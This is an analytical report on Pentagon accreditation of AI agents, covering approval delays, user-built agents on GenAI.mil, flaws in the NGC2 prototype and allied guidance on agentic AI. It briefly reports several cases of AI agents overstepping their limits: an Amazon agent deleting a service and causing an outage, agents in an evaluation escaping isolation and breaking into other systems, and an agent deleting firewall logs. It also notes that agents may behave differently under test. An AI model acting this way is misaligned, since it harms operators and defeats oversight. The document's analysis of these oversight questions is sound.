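Faster approval would not eliminate workarounds. Kane and Chaudhry warn that if the Pentagon rushes evaluation to meet its 30-day target, operators will learn to distrust the models and bypass them. But slow approval drives people toward tools that leave no official record. If an officer drafts a supply plan with a chatbot at home, the plan looks like the officer's own work, so nobody at headquarters knows to check the agent's judgment.

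### When a delay is worth having

A delay can still be valuable if people use it to prepare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planning agent gets 10 of every 100 draft orders wrong and officers catch half the mistakes. If the staff does nothing during a year's delay, five bad orders in every 100 will go out when the agent arrives. If officers spend the year learning to catch eight of the ten, only two will. The staff also avoids the agent's mistakes during that year, although tired officers working by hand will make their own.

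The preparation could consist of testing. Before the wait ends, someone independent of the company would need to measure the agent's errors on the kind of planning the headquarters does and compare them with the officers' errors. The 18th Airborne Corps made such a comparison for Maven, so it is feasible. A set of old supply problems with known answers would be more useful than a single test result, because models change every few months and evaluators could rerun the set on each new version.

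Training could also improve if officers practiced on drafts with planted errors, under the time pressure of a real operation, and the headquarters recorded how many they caught. To show that the training worked, the share of errors caught would have to rise and stay higher after months of working with an agent that is usually right, because a certificate for attending a course would show very little.

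The wait could also give Congress or the Pentagon time to write rules. The most useful rule against creep would treat any change that moves a judgment from an officer to an agent as significant, even if it involves no new data or software. Someone would then have to sign off on the ranking and the draft order in the table.

None of this helps if officers spend the year using unapproved tools, because they will have formed their habits before the training starts. Somebody must also be able to refuse or restrict the agent if the tests go badly. The preparation has to be updated as the agents change, because a test of summaries is of limited use if the version that arrives writes orders.

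An outsider could check each of these conditions through evidence such as test results, error-catching rates or a revised rule on significant changes. One early sign is poor. Congress authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for AI, but Kane and Chaudhry found in August 2026 that the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three.

The length of the wait currently depends on the authorizing official's queue and the state of the paperwork, so it could end before anyone has tested the planning agent or continue long after the agent has passed every test. To make the wait useful, the official could sign the ATO for summaries now and withhold write access until the officers have shown they can catch the agent's mistakes.

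## Does a security review examine what an agent will do?

An official who approves an agent for summaries but withholds write access is using the security review to decide what the agent may do. People who value the barriers as a safeguard expect reviews to work at least partly like this, while those who think the barriers only delay agents expect reviewers to check the network and paperwork and ignore the agent's role in the staff's decisions.

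### The Army's memo on its command system

Accreditation seems most useful in the case of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with real-time data. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, had won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies, and boasted that it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award. A memo of September 5, 2025, warned about the prototype. Gabriele Chiulli, who wrote it, was the Army's chief technology officer and the prototype's authorizing official, the person whose approval the system needed.

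*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes a system in which any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need. The system kept no log of what users did. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote. It also ran other companies' applications that had never had an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more had over 200 flaws each. Nobody had yet assessed the flaws in those three, so the counts reflect unfinished checking as much as danger. Chiulli told the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an adversary could probably get into it and stay there unseen. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes a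 further complaint about a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which does not address the complaint about other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army sort and fix the flaws. He also said that most of the problems took days or weeks to resolve and that one application still needed work, according to *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. The Army does not appear to have published a retest, so the claim that the repairs were quick rests on statements from the Army and Anduril.

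The program continued, although in December 2025 Congress was considering holding back half of its funding until there was enough proof that the system worked (The Washington Times, 2025). The Army kept testing with the 4th Infantry Division and, after ten months, chose Anduril to supply the common data baseline for the wider system (Defense Daily). By the end of July 2026, Army leaders were working out how to extend NGC2 across the force, with nearly $4 billion at stake in the next year's budget (Lawrence, 2026).

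Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a platform with more than 40 applications, from which the Army has excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements. Joe Welch, who oversees the modernization of the Army's command systems, said every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment, and security teams keep scanning it afterwards. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether somebody had compromised it.

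The faults in the NGC2 prototype would have removed almost every limit on what an AI agent could read. In September 2025, an agent using an ordinary soldier's login could have opened all the classified data on the platform, and no log would have recorded it. An authorizing official noticed the faults while NGC2 was still a prototype, and the Army says it fixed them. An official would also need working access rules and logs to keep the planning agent out of the orders system.

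The reported findings concern who could access the data, whether anyone could trace what users did, and whether the code was sound. They don't address what the applications recommend or which decisions officers leave to them, although the platform includes tools for military planning. Automatic quarantine has the same gap. It relies on monitoring tools that look for unusual behavior, so it would miss a planning agent that ranks the wrong unit first every morning.

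### Assessors and AI models

Any competent security specialist would recognize open access, missing logs and flawed code, but assessing AI models requires different expertise. Carroll argues that the skills needed to assess a model's training data and how it reaches decisions are nothing like those needed to complete a security package. Assessors also have to understand the threats, the software and the mission, a combination that Carroll considers rare in one person and nearly impossible to staff across the military. Some assessors already struggle with containers, a standard way of packaging software so that it runs the same on different machines.

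In Carroll's drone example, the engineers and the program manager decide to submit static documents instead of output from the company's automated tests, because they expect that the assessor will not know the tools. The assessor has no experience with AI-enabled systems and wants documents that the company cannot supply, because the way the model works makes some of the usual evidence meaningless or impossible to produce. The engineers spend weeks rewriting their documents in terms the assessor will accept. The assessment is complete after a month, but it has dealt more with translating between engineers and compliance staff than with threats to AI.

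The scene is hypothetical, and Carroll has no count of how many assessors understand AI. It is good evidence of how a review can overlook what matters, but not of how often that happens. The Army's memo does not contradict Carroll's scene, since Chiulli's findings required little knowledge of AI models.

The Risk Management Framework covers how people use a system for a particular mission, so an assessor would also be entitled to ask what officers will do with the planning agent's ranking. But an assessor who understands neither the model nor supply planning is unlikely to think of asking.

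### Approved platforms and the agents that users build

Many military agents are probably never reviewed by an assessor. On an approved platform, a program can inherit most of its security controls. By Carroll's figure, the inherited share is more than 80 percent, so a program that needs 400 controls would have to meet fewer than 80 itself. Inheritance makes sense for firewalls and login checks, which work in much the same way whatever application runs on the platform. The remaining controls are specific to the application, and a reviewer would have to use those to examine an agent's behavior.

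On GenAI.mil, users also make the applications. In March 2026, Google introduced a tool there called Agent Designer (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). Users describe in ordinary language what they want to accomplish, and the tool guides them and then writes the agent. These agents have an ATO at IL5, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026). In practice, officials approved the tool and the environment it runs in, and users then built agents that no official had seen.

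Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, had expected users to build a handful of agents. They built over 40,000 in the first week, according to *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page on Defense One. A Pentagon official counted more than 103,000 by mid-April, and in May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* put the number at "hundreds of thousands". Google's latest figure is more than half a million.

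Most of these agents probably get little use. The official who gave Breaking Defense the April count also reported 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person using one agent once. That averages about eleven sessions per agent, and a popular agent can account for thousands, so people must have tried many of the others only a few times. But some of the popular ones draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. A person is supposed to review each draft.

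The Pentagon does not appear to review agents individually before people use them. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* told all three million of its personnel that they could build agents and share them with their teams "for immediate deployment", which leaves little time for a review. Robert Malpass, the deputy AI chief for intelligence, said a test and evaluation team has been working on how to judge the safety and reliability of workflows that use AI. That work is more relevant to an agent's behavior than the ATO is, but the Pentagon has not said how many agents the team has tested.

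The Pentagon also does not seem to have published a list of the systems in which the agents can change records or send messages. Most might only read and draft, since the department's examples are after-action reports, memos based on images, and apps that analyze financial data. Breaking Defense describes an Amazon agent, Kiro, that had too much permission. It reportedly tried to upgrade a service by deleting it and starting again. It did not need anyone's approval to do this, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

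Other companies are also getting approval for whole platforms. Salesforce's *Missionforce National Security Unveils IL5-Authorized AI Agents and Apps* (2026) announces an IL5 authorization for the company's tools for building and running agents. In its example, an agent compares equipment records with parts inventories around the world, finds that a depot is short of a part, and starts a purchase order "for human review". Salesforce does not describe this review as a condition of the authorization, so a customer might be free to drop it.

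Pentagon officials disagree about how much control all this gives them. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense said that the ATO shows the agents meet "rigorous security controls" and that the framework behind it "defines clear operational boundaries". The intelligence security official who told Defense One that governing all the agents would be nearly impossible also considered tracking each one's performance a major challenge. The reporter paraphrased those remarks, and the official is not directly involved in Agent Network. But the official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, which makes the admission more credible.

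Both officials could be right. The platform may keep every agent at the right impact level and behind a secure login while nobody knows what half a million agents are advising their users to do. Staff cuts make this harder to find out, because an office that uses agents to replace people has fewer people left to check the agents' drafts. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes a senior official, Glassman, who said that the Pentagon had "lost some really, really good people" to its resignation program and presented GenAI.mil as a way to help with the shortage.

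The same arrangement could soon reach operational planning. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that the Pentagon would extend the most advanced commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programs (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). At the same conference, Stanley said the department was looking at how to change the way it integrates agents. He also wanted models that are "fit for purpose", but his reason was the cost and scarcity of computing power. If the Pentagon also puts Agent Designer or a similar tool on the secret network, a logistics officer could build the planning agent in an afternoon, without a separate ATO.

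### Newer guidance on agents

Government cybersecurity agencies have started to recommend a closer look at what agents do. The fullest advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The American agencies include the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon. NSA (2026) "encouraged" defense-sector organizations to adopt the advice, so it is not binding.

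The agencies recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this advice rules out the planning agent, which handles secret reports and influences which units get fuel. The Pentagon announced Agent Network, which is even riskier, eight weeks after the NSA helped publish the guidance.

Much of the agencies' advice concerns permissions. In one scenario, an organization gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its work. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can alter contracts and approve payments, while the logs show a trusted agent doing its job. A headquarters that reviews an agent's permissions only when its ATO expires takes a similar risk. The agencies recommend giving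 every agent its own identity, listing it in a registry, refusing access to unlisted agents, and checking each agent's authorization at every request. A registry for GenAI.mil would need more than half a million entries.

The agencies also want organizations to rate each action an agent can take by its likely impact and how easy it is to undo, and to require human approval before high-impact actions. People, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In one example from the guidance, an agent that installs software updates has write access to every file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

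The agencies recommend that agents approved for low-risk tasks should not be able to move into riskier ones autonomously, which comes close to addressing autonomy creep. But in a headquarters, the staff usually enlarge the agent's role, for instance by asking it to rank units. The agencies suggest mandatory human approval for "decision-making steps", which could cover a ranking, but they do not suggest measuring whether the approving officer reads it carefully. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals against giving agents broad "decision-making authority", which is the plainest official advice on delegated judgment so far.

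Assessors who wanted to follow the guidance would lack good tests. The agencies acknowledge that slight differences in wording can change the results of current evaluations, and that these results only partly reflect real conditions. They think the resulting gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They also warn that an agent may behave differently during testing.

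NIST plans a series of control overlays for AI systems that authorizing officials could use more directly. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance adapted from NIST's standard baselines. One overlay would cover single agents and another would cover several agents working together. Military systems already take their controls from NIST's catalogue, so these overlays could give assessors specific things to check in an agent.

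The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Protecting integrity includes preventing improper changes, so the overlays could well limit write access. But NIST describes systems of several agents as capable of "autonomous decision-making" with limited human supervision, and treats this autonomy as a feature of the system being secured. An assessor using such an overlay could confirm that nobody had tampered with the agents' decisions without asking whether an officer should make them instead.

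### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command's supervision of its agents goes beyond reviewing documents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, with nearly a dozen people under a colonel, to build agents for a few jobs such as data engineer. The task force has since mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents. It trains the agents and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before letting them work in the Army's part of the military network. Human operators check an agent's work and retrain it before moving on to the next task.

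Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, says it intends to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". Under this approach, people would watch what an agent does before deciding each time whether to give it more freedom. The agents would still gain autonomy, but through deliberate decisions rather than autonomy creep.

Eubank said none of the agents "have strayed to this point", but the evidence is thin because the command wants to use them and has not published any results. Concern about straying is reasonable, since in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI evaluation got past their isolation and broke into another company's systems. But an agent that stays within its permissions can still make poor decisions. Eubank also said the command treats each agent "just like a human operator", whereas the allied agencies warn that controls designed for people do not always work for agents.

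The method may be hard to copy in a headquarters. About a dozen people can check the work of agents in a few narrow roles, but they can't check the work of half a million agents. Network defense also provides clearer feedback than supply planning. Investigators can often establish whether an intruder was there, while a staff may never learn whether the fuel should have gone to another unit.

### Evidence that would settle the question

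The most useful evidence would be the conditions that officials attach to agents' ATOs. If the Pentagon released the conditions for 50 agents, and many of them let an agent read supply reports but required an officer's approval before it posted an order, reviewers would clearly be deciding what agents may do. If the conditions covered only encryption, log-ins and patching schedules, reviewers would be protecting the network and leaving the staff to decide what judgment to delegate to agents.

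Secrecy is a weaker objection to disclosure than it looks. Carroll argues that the government can publish its critical security controls without exposing any system's vulnerabilities. An enemy would learn little about how to break in from a rule that an officer must approve orders. If even that is too sensitive, the Pentagon could give the details to Congress and publish only the number of agents with write access and the kinds of system they can change. For GenAI.mil, it could start by publishing how many of the half a million agents can change anything outside their own drafts.

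Researchers could also test the assessors by preparing two security packages for the planning agent, with the same model, data and network. In one, the agent only summarizes fuel reports. In the other, it also ranks the units and drafts the order. Each assessor would receive one package at random, without knowing the purpose of the test. If assessors with the second package asked more about the officers' role or recommended tighter conditions, they would be detecting a transfer of judgment that involves no new access. If both groups asked much the same questions, a staff could hand the ranking to the agent without assessors noticing.

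## How long do the barriers last once leaders want them gone?

How long assessors take to review an agent matters to anyone who values the barriers as a delay. Since January 2026, Hegseth has wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. The White House agreed, and most of the companies were eager to help, but the largest changes took more than six months or are still unfinished.

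| Change | When leaders announced it | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on GenAI.mil | December 2025 | It arrived at IL5 on August 31, 2026 | Almost nine months |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | February 2026 | It arrived at IL5 on August 31, 2026 | More than six months |
| Anthropic's models off classified networks | February 2026 | The Pentagon had stopped using them by early October | About seven months |
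| Models from eight companies on IL6 and IL7 networks | May 2026 | Staff were using at least two by September | Unknown for the rest |
| Agent Network | January 2026 | The Pentagon named its partners in June but had missed the July deadline for demonstrations | Unfinished |

### ChatGPT on an approved platform

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. The War Department (2025) said that every tool on the platform was certified for IL5, the highest unclassified level. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that officials expected OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude to follow soon. The platform added ChatGPT and Grok almost nine months later and never added Claude.

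*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's approval followed "months of security testing". Contract talks and engineering may account for some of the wait, and the Pentagon has not published a breakdown. But ChatGPT was joining a platform that already worked at the right security level, and the department's leaders had publicly promised it. A start-up bringing the planning agent to the same network would have neither advantage.

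Approving a model also does not connect it to the other software an agent needs to use. In September, an official with access to GenAI.mil complained that it had "no API access", meaning other programs could not connect to it, and that it could not work inside an email inbox. "I can't build agents," the official told Vincent (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

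Taken literally, the official's statement contradicts Google's count of more than half a million agents on the platform. The official probably meant agents that can fetch data from other programs and act in them. If so, most agents on GenAI.mil can work only with what their users give them, and few could alter another office's records. That would be reassuring, but it is one person's account, and other users may have more permissions. The official also claimed to get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, so people will probably keep asking for agents that connect to other programs.

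### Replacing Claude on classified networks

The classified networks are a better test because leaders set a deadline. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

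After a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, President Trump gave the military six months to phase it out, PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports. The order that followed covered every military system, including nuclear command and missile defense, according to The Defense Post's *Pentagon Memo Sets 180-Day Countdown to Pull Anthropic AI From Military Systems*. The phase-out gave leaders a strong reason to help the replacements through review.

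A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". Claude's replacement still had to pass security reviews, and staff had to rebuild whatever they had built around Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

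In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, expected to need more than a month just to start the move away from Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved, that Maven had switched "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

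The Pentagon seems to have roughly kept to that. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carries a BBC report from October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), on the South Korean site iNews24, summarizes the same report and adds that the original target was the end of August, which the Pentagon missed because Claude was built into several systems. 정 puts the delay at about two months, although going by these dates it seems closer to five weeks.

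Seven months is therefore a fair estimate of how long the Pentagon needs to replace a model throughout its classified networks when its leaders insist, but not a good one for a new agent. When ChatGPT or Grok replaced Claude, the data feeds and user accounts were largely in place, whereas someone would have to approve and build them for the planning agent. The seven months also included time staff spent reworking their tools, not just security review.

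### What runs on classified networks now

On May 1, eight companies agreed to put their technology on the IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Kane and Chaudhry describe this as expanding the list of authorized suppliers from one to eight. The War Department, however, announced only that the companies will provide resources to deploy their products at both levels, which commits them to the work but doesn't mean their ATOs have been signed. Some of the eight are also better known for chips or cloud computing than for AI models.

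Michael's remarks in September indicate that at least ChatGPT and Grok now run in Maven. He said users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either, though he was defending his own decision. 정 also names Google among the replacements. The Pentagon does not appear to have published which models run at which level.

There is less evidence about agents. Kahn said in March that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It ran on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to anything that could, for example, send a command to a weapon. Agent Network is supposed to go well beyond that, but no public source confirms that its agents have started work on a secret or top-secret network.

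GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* says that the Pentagon launched Agent Network in June, while Kane and Chaudhry say that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating the pace-setting projects, which include Agent Network. Both can be right, because GovCIO Media describes the launch as pairing military commands with technology companies, which the Pentagon could do before any agent worked. A demonstration would have needed agents that did something useful in near-operational conditions.

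Kane and Chaudhry also write that the department has made no statement about the status of the projects. That is fair if they mean progress since the deadline, but too strong if they include the June announcement. Nobody has said publicly whether accreditation delayed Agent Network. Accreditation is a plausible cause because the agents would probably need both military and intelligence approval, but unfinished software and a shortage of engineers are also plausible.

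### How an approval can take a day or two years

Stanley said at a conference in June that an ATO can take up to two years. Kane and Chaudhry give 12 to 18 months. The 20 projects in the cybersecurity firm's survey that Carroll cites took up to 36 months.

The best-known recent numbers come from a survey that the research firm GovExec Intelligence ran for the software company Second Front Systems. The survey covered 200 Pentagon decision-makers who take part in the ATO process. Second Front Systems' *Policy says move faster* (2026), a sponsored article in Defense One, says approvals still take 12 to 18 months or longer. No respondent reported an approval time under six months, even in organizations that say they use reciprocity.

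Second Front sells a platform that promises faster approval, so it has a commercial interest in finding that approval is slow. The survey also relies on respondents' reports of how long approvals take, which may be less accurate than dated records. Kane and Chaudhry appear to rely on the same survey, at least for the six-month finding, so their article and Second Front's should not count as independent confirmation.

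Ninety-seven percent of the respondents thought more reciprocity would speed up approvals. Under "presumptive" reciprocity, officials would accept one another's assessments by default, but 44 percent called this largely aspirational and another 9 percent called it impossible. Matt Conner, Second Front's security chief and a former authorizing official at an intelligence agency, describes the common attitude as "If we didn't do it, I don't trust it."

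Yet some programs advertise an "ATO in a day". Carroll finds that nearly all such claims come from programs that already have an approval, a working relationship with an official and automated security checks. These programs get permission for their next version in a day.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the start-up behind the planning agent spends seven months finding an official, getting access to the right websites and agreeing on the controls. It then spends four months on documents and the assessment and four more in the queue, so the first ATO takes 15 months. For the next version, the official is known, the controls are settled and automated scans produce the evidence. If the official has also agreed to approve the process for making updates, the company could release the new version that afternoon. The program manager's complaint about a 15-month wait and the company's advertised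 same-afternoon release can therefore both be accurate, because the first describes the initial approval and the second describes an update.

ChatGPT's wait falls between these extremes because it was a new product joining an approved platform. The wait for an agent built inside Maven would be closer to the afternoon, so the delay is likely to be shortest on the platforms that already have the most users and data.

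### NIPRGPT and NATO's purchase of Maven

Two cases from 2025 show how widely a system can spread once it has been approved or bought. The Air Force introduced NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot for the unclassified network, in 2024. In April 2025, the Army reportedly blocked it from Army networks over data security concerns. The two services handle the same kinds of unclassified data on the same wider network, so classification did not require the block. The Army also had its own chatbots and lost little by refusing. GenAI.mil, by contrast, came from the secretary's office and was meant for every service from the start, so an individual service had much less room to refuse it.

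NATO bought a version of Maven from Palantir in March 2025. The alliance said the purchase took six months from setting out its requirement to acquiring the system, and called it one of the fastest in its history. The six months cover the buying, so they do not show how long NATO's security review took. American commands had also used Palantir's product for years, so a small company with a new agent could not expect the 32 allies to move as quickly.

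### How far behind a reviewed model falls

Slow reviews matter more for AI than for most software because companies replace their models so often. If a new version comes out every *m* months and a review takes *R* months, the version that was newest when the review began is *R*/*m* versions behind when it ends. With a new version every three months:

- a 12-month review ends 4 versions behind
- an 18-month review ends 6 versions behind
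- a 24-month review, Stanley's upper figure, ends 8 versions behind

The gap between the model in use and the newest one keeps growing after the official signs the ATO. If the review takes 12 to 18 months and the program runs the same model for the life of a one-year ATO, the model will be 8 to 10 versions behind when the ATO expires. With a three-year ATO, it will be 16 to 18 versions behind. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, users would wait one month out of every three for the newest model and have it for the other two.

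These figures assume that nobody may change the model during or after the review. But the Pentagon's guidance on AI security typically lets a program add a model to an approved system without a new ATO. The figures therefore apply much better to a newcomer waiting for its first approval than to Maven, where other models had replaced Claude by September.

Quick replacement also has a drawback. Kahn told Scientific American that she worried about a slightly higher risk of automation bias while the military switched from Claude, because people would still be checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The users with the most customized tools had learned the most about Claude's weaknesses, so they would have to change their checking habits the most.

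If the planning agent got a new model every three months, the officers using it would have to learn a new set of errors four times a year. An officer who knows that the old model confuses two types of fuel truck will look for that error and may miss a new one. A staff with an older model gets worse drafts but has more time to learn where they go wrong. This is a benefit of slow approval, although the Pentagon could get the same benefit by approving models quickly and replacing them less often.

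### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

The table shows which of the planning agent's main requirements the Board can waive, given that it cannot override a statute.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Can the Board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| A government official accepts the security risk | Federal information security law | No |
| The agency's security program follows NIST standards | Federal information security law | No, but NIST expects agencies to tailor the list of controls |
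| Officials meet deadlines and give written reasons for delays | Defense law for fiscal 2026 | No |
| The program uses a particular office's forms, or repeats another service's assessment | Pentagon or local policy | Yes |
| A data owner must agree before the agent reads ordinary operational data | Mostly Pentagon policy | Probably |
| An intelligence official approves the use of compartmented intelligence | The intelligence community's own chain of authority | No |
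| Secret data stays off unclassified networks | Presidential order | Presumably not |

The statutory minimum is less demanding than it sounds, because the law does not say how long the official must spend deciding whether to accept the risk. If the Board waived everything it could, a program might still have to meet a short list of controls and get one signature. That could take weeks, and the signature would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves.

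Congress has also begun passing laws to speed up approvals. As Carroll describes it, the defense law for fiscal 2025 told the military to write a policy under which officials accept security analysis that another service has already approved. Section 1521 of the fiscal 2026 law goes further by setting department-wide deadlines, letting programs appeal stalled approvals, and requiring regular reports to Congress on ATO decisions and denials. Carroll considers it the only reform that changes officials' incentives, because they now have to give written reasons for delays. The section does not apply to the intelligence agencies, so an agent that reads raw intelligence could get its military approval on schedule and still have to wait for theirs.

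The Board does not appear to have published any of its waivers. Kane and Chaudhry credit the Pentagon with removing barriers over the previous 18 months, but they do not name a requirement that the Board waived. The Board was only about seven months old when they wrote in August 2026, so the Pentagon must have removed some of those barriers before the Board existed. The reports to Congress could finally provide reliable approval times, but a list of approvals and denials might not show which rules the Board waived.

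Waivers also cannot remove some delays. Kane and Chaudhry write that getting an engineer a security clearance takes most of a year. Accrediting a Pentagon-owned computing facility takes 6 to 18 months, and can take more than two years if the facility is classified or complex. The Board could shorten the paperwork for a data center, but someone would still have to build it and find cleared people to run it.

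Barriers between datasets seem to fall much faster. Stanley told GovCIO Media that the Pentagon's War Data Platform, which gives AI applications standardized access to data, took in dozens of new feeds "in real time" during the war with Iran. He did not say who had owned the data or whether anyone objected. But if his account is right, data owners who might have withheld their data for months in peacetime shared it within the 38-day campaign.

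### Reforms since 2025

In 2025, Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, said that she was "blowing up" the Risk Management Framework and its ATOs, which she called "stupid" and "archaic". The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which the Pentagon announced that September, is less radical than her words suggest. Its phases follow the old steps, but it gives more weight to automation, reciprocity, continuous monitoring and a smaller set of critical controls. Carroll thinks it is too new to assess, but expects it to help most with cloud software that fits an approved platform. It offers less to companies that did not design their products for government security rules.

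Software Fast Track, another Pentagon initiative, also favors continuous monitoring over a single inspection for software that changes often, according to Kane and Chaudhry. This suits the planning agent after its release, but a newcomer still spends months looking for an official.

The Pentagon's newest guidance aims to speed up software development but also adds checks. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed the guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" on August 31, 2026, the day ChatGPT became available on GenAI.mil. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that it encourages offices to reuse one another's software and to write more software with AI. Developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and record the models and versions they used. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions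 critical to security or safety.

Under this rule, a person would have to approve AI-written changes to the code that controls the planning agent's logins. The rule would probably not apply if the staff merely told the agent to start ranking units, because that would not change any code.

A more promising part of the instruction requires military organizations to verify before deployment that an AI capability's performance benchmarks are sufficient, and to keep monitoring them while it is in use. The Pentagon's earlier AI security guide set no performance expectations, so this begins to fill the gap between security review and capability evaluation. But each organization works out the requirements for its own uses, so a logistics staff in a hurry could measure how quickly the agent drafts an order and never measure how often officers catch its mistakes.

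The Pentagon is also trying out AI agents on the approval process itself. Stanley said generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks for which people now "type out massive pages of documents every time".

Agents that draft security packages would save engineers a lot of tedious work, but the same number of authorizing officials would still have to review the packages. If every program can produce its package in a week, the packages may wait longer for review. A complete-looking package would also be weaker evidence of a careful program, because an agent can produce one even for a badly secured system.

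Conner also wants to automate the next step, with machines analyzing data from the system and presenting "a provisional risk recommendation to a decision maker". This could be a better basis for a decision than old documents, because the machines could check the system as it runs today. But an overloaded official would have strong reasons to accept the recommendation without examining it closely, just as a busy officer might sign the planning agent's draft order.

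## Do separate databases restrain agents or mislead them?

Even if an official approves the planning agent quickly, the maintenance office can still deny it access to the repair records, so that it chooses trucks from an older list. The draft order will look as finished as one based on the repair records, and the officer who signs it may not realize that the agent had no access to information about which trucks had broken down.

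A closed database restrains an agent only if the missing data makes the agent stop or a person take over, and software often continues without it. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting AI was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while rating its own confidence at 90 percent, Air Force Times reports. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data. Flawed training data is a different problem from a database the software cannot open, but in both cases the user gets a confident answer with no sign of what is missing.

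### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission later counted 157 deaths.

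The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. By 2026 the school had its own website, but the American target database still listed the building as a naval facility.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a *Los Angeles Times* report on how this happened. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind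 schedule. The Government Accountability Office flagged long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020, more than five years before the strike.

*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, relays an American report from September and gives a similar account. It adds that satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. The imagery used for the target was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, it may already have shown a school to anyone who looked closely, and its age would not fully explain the mistake.

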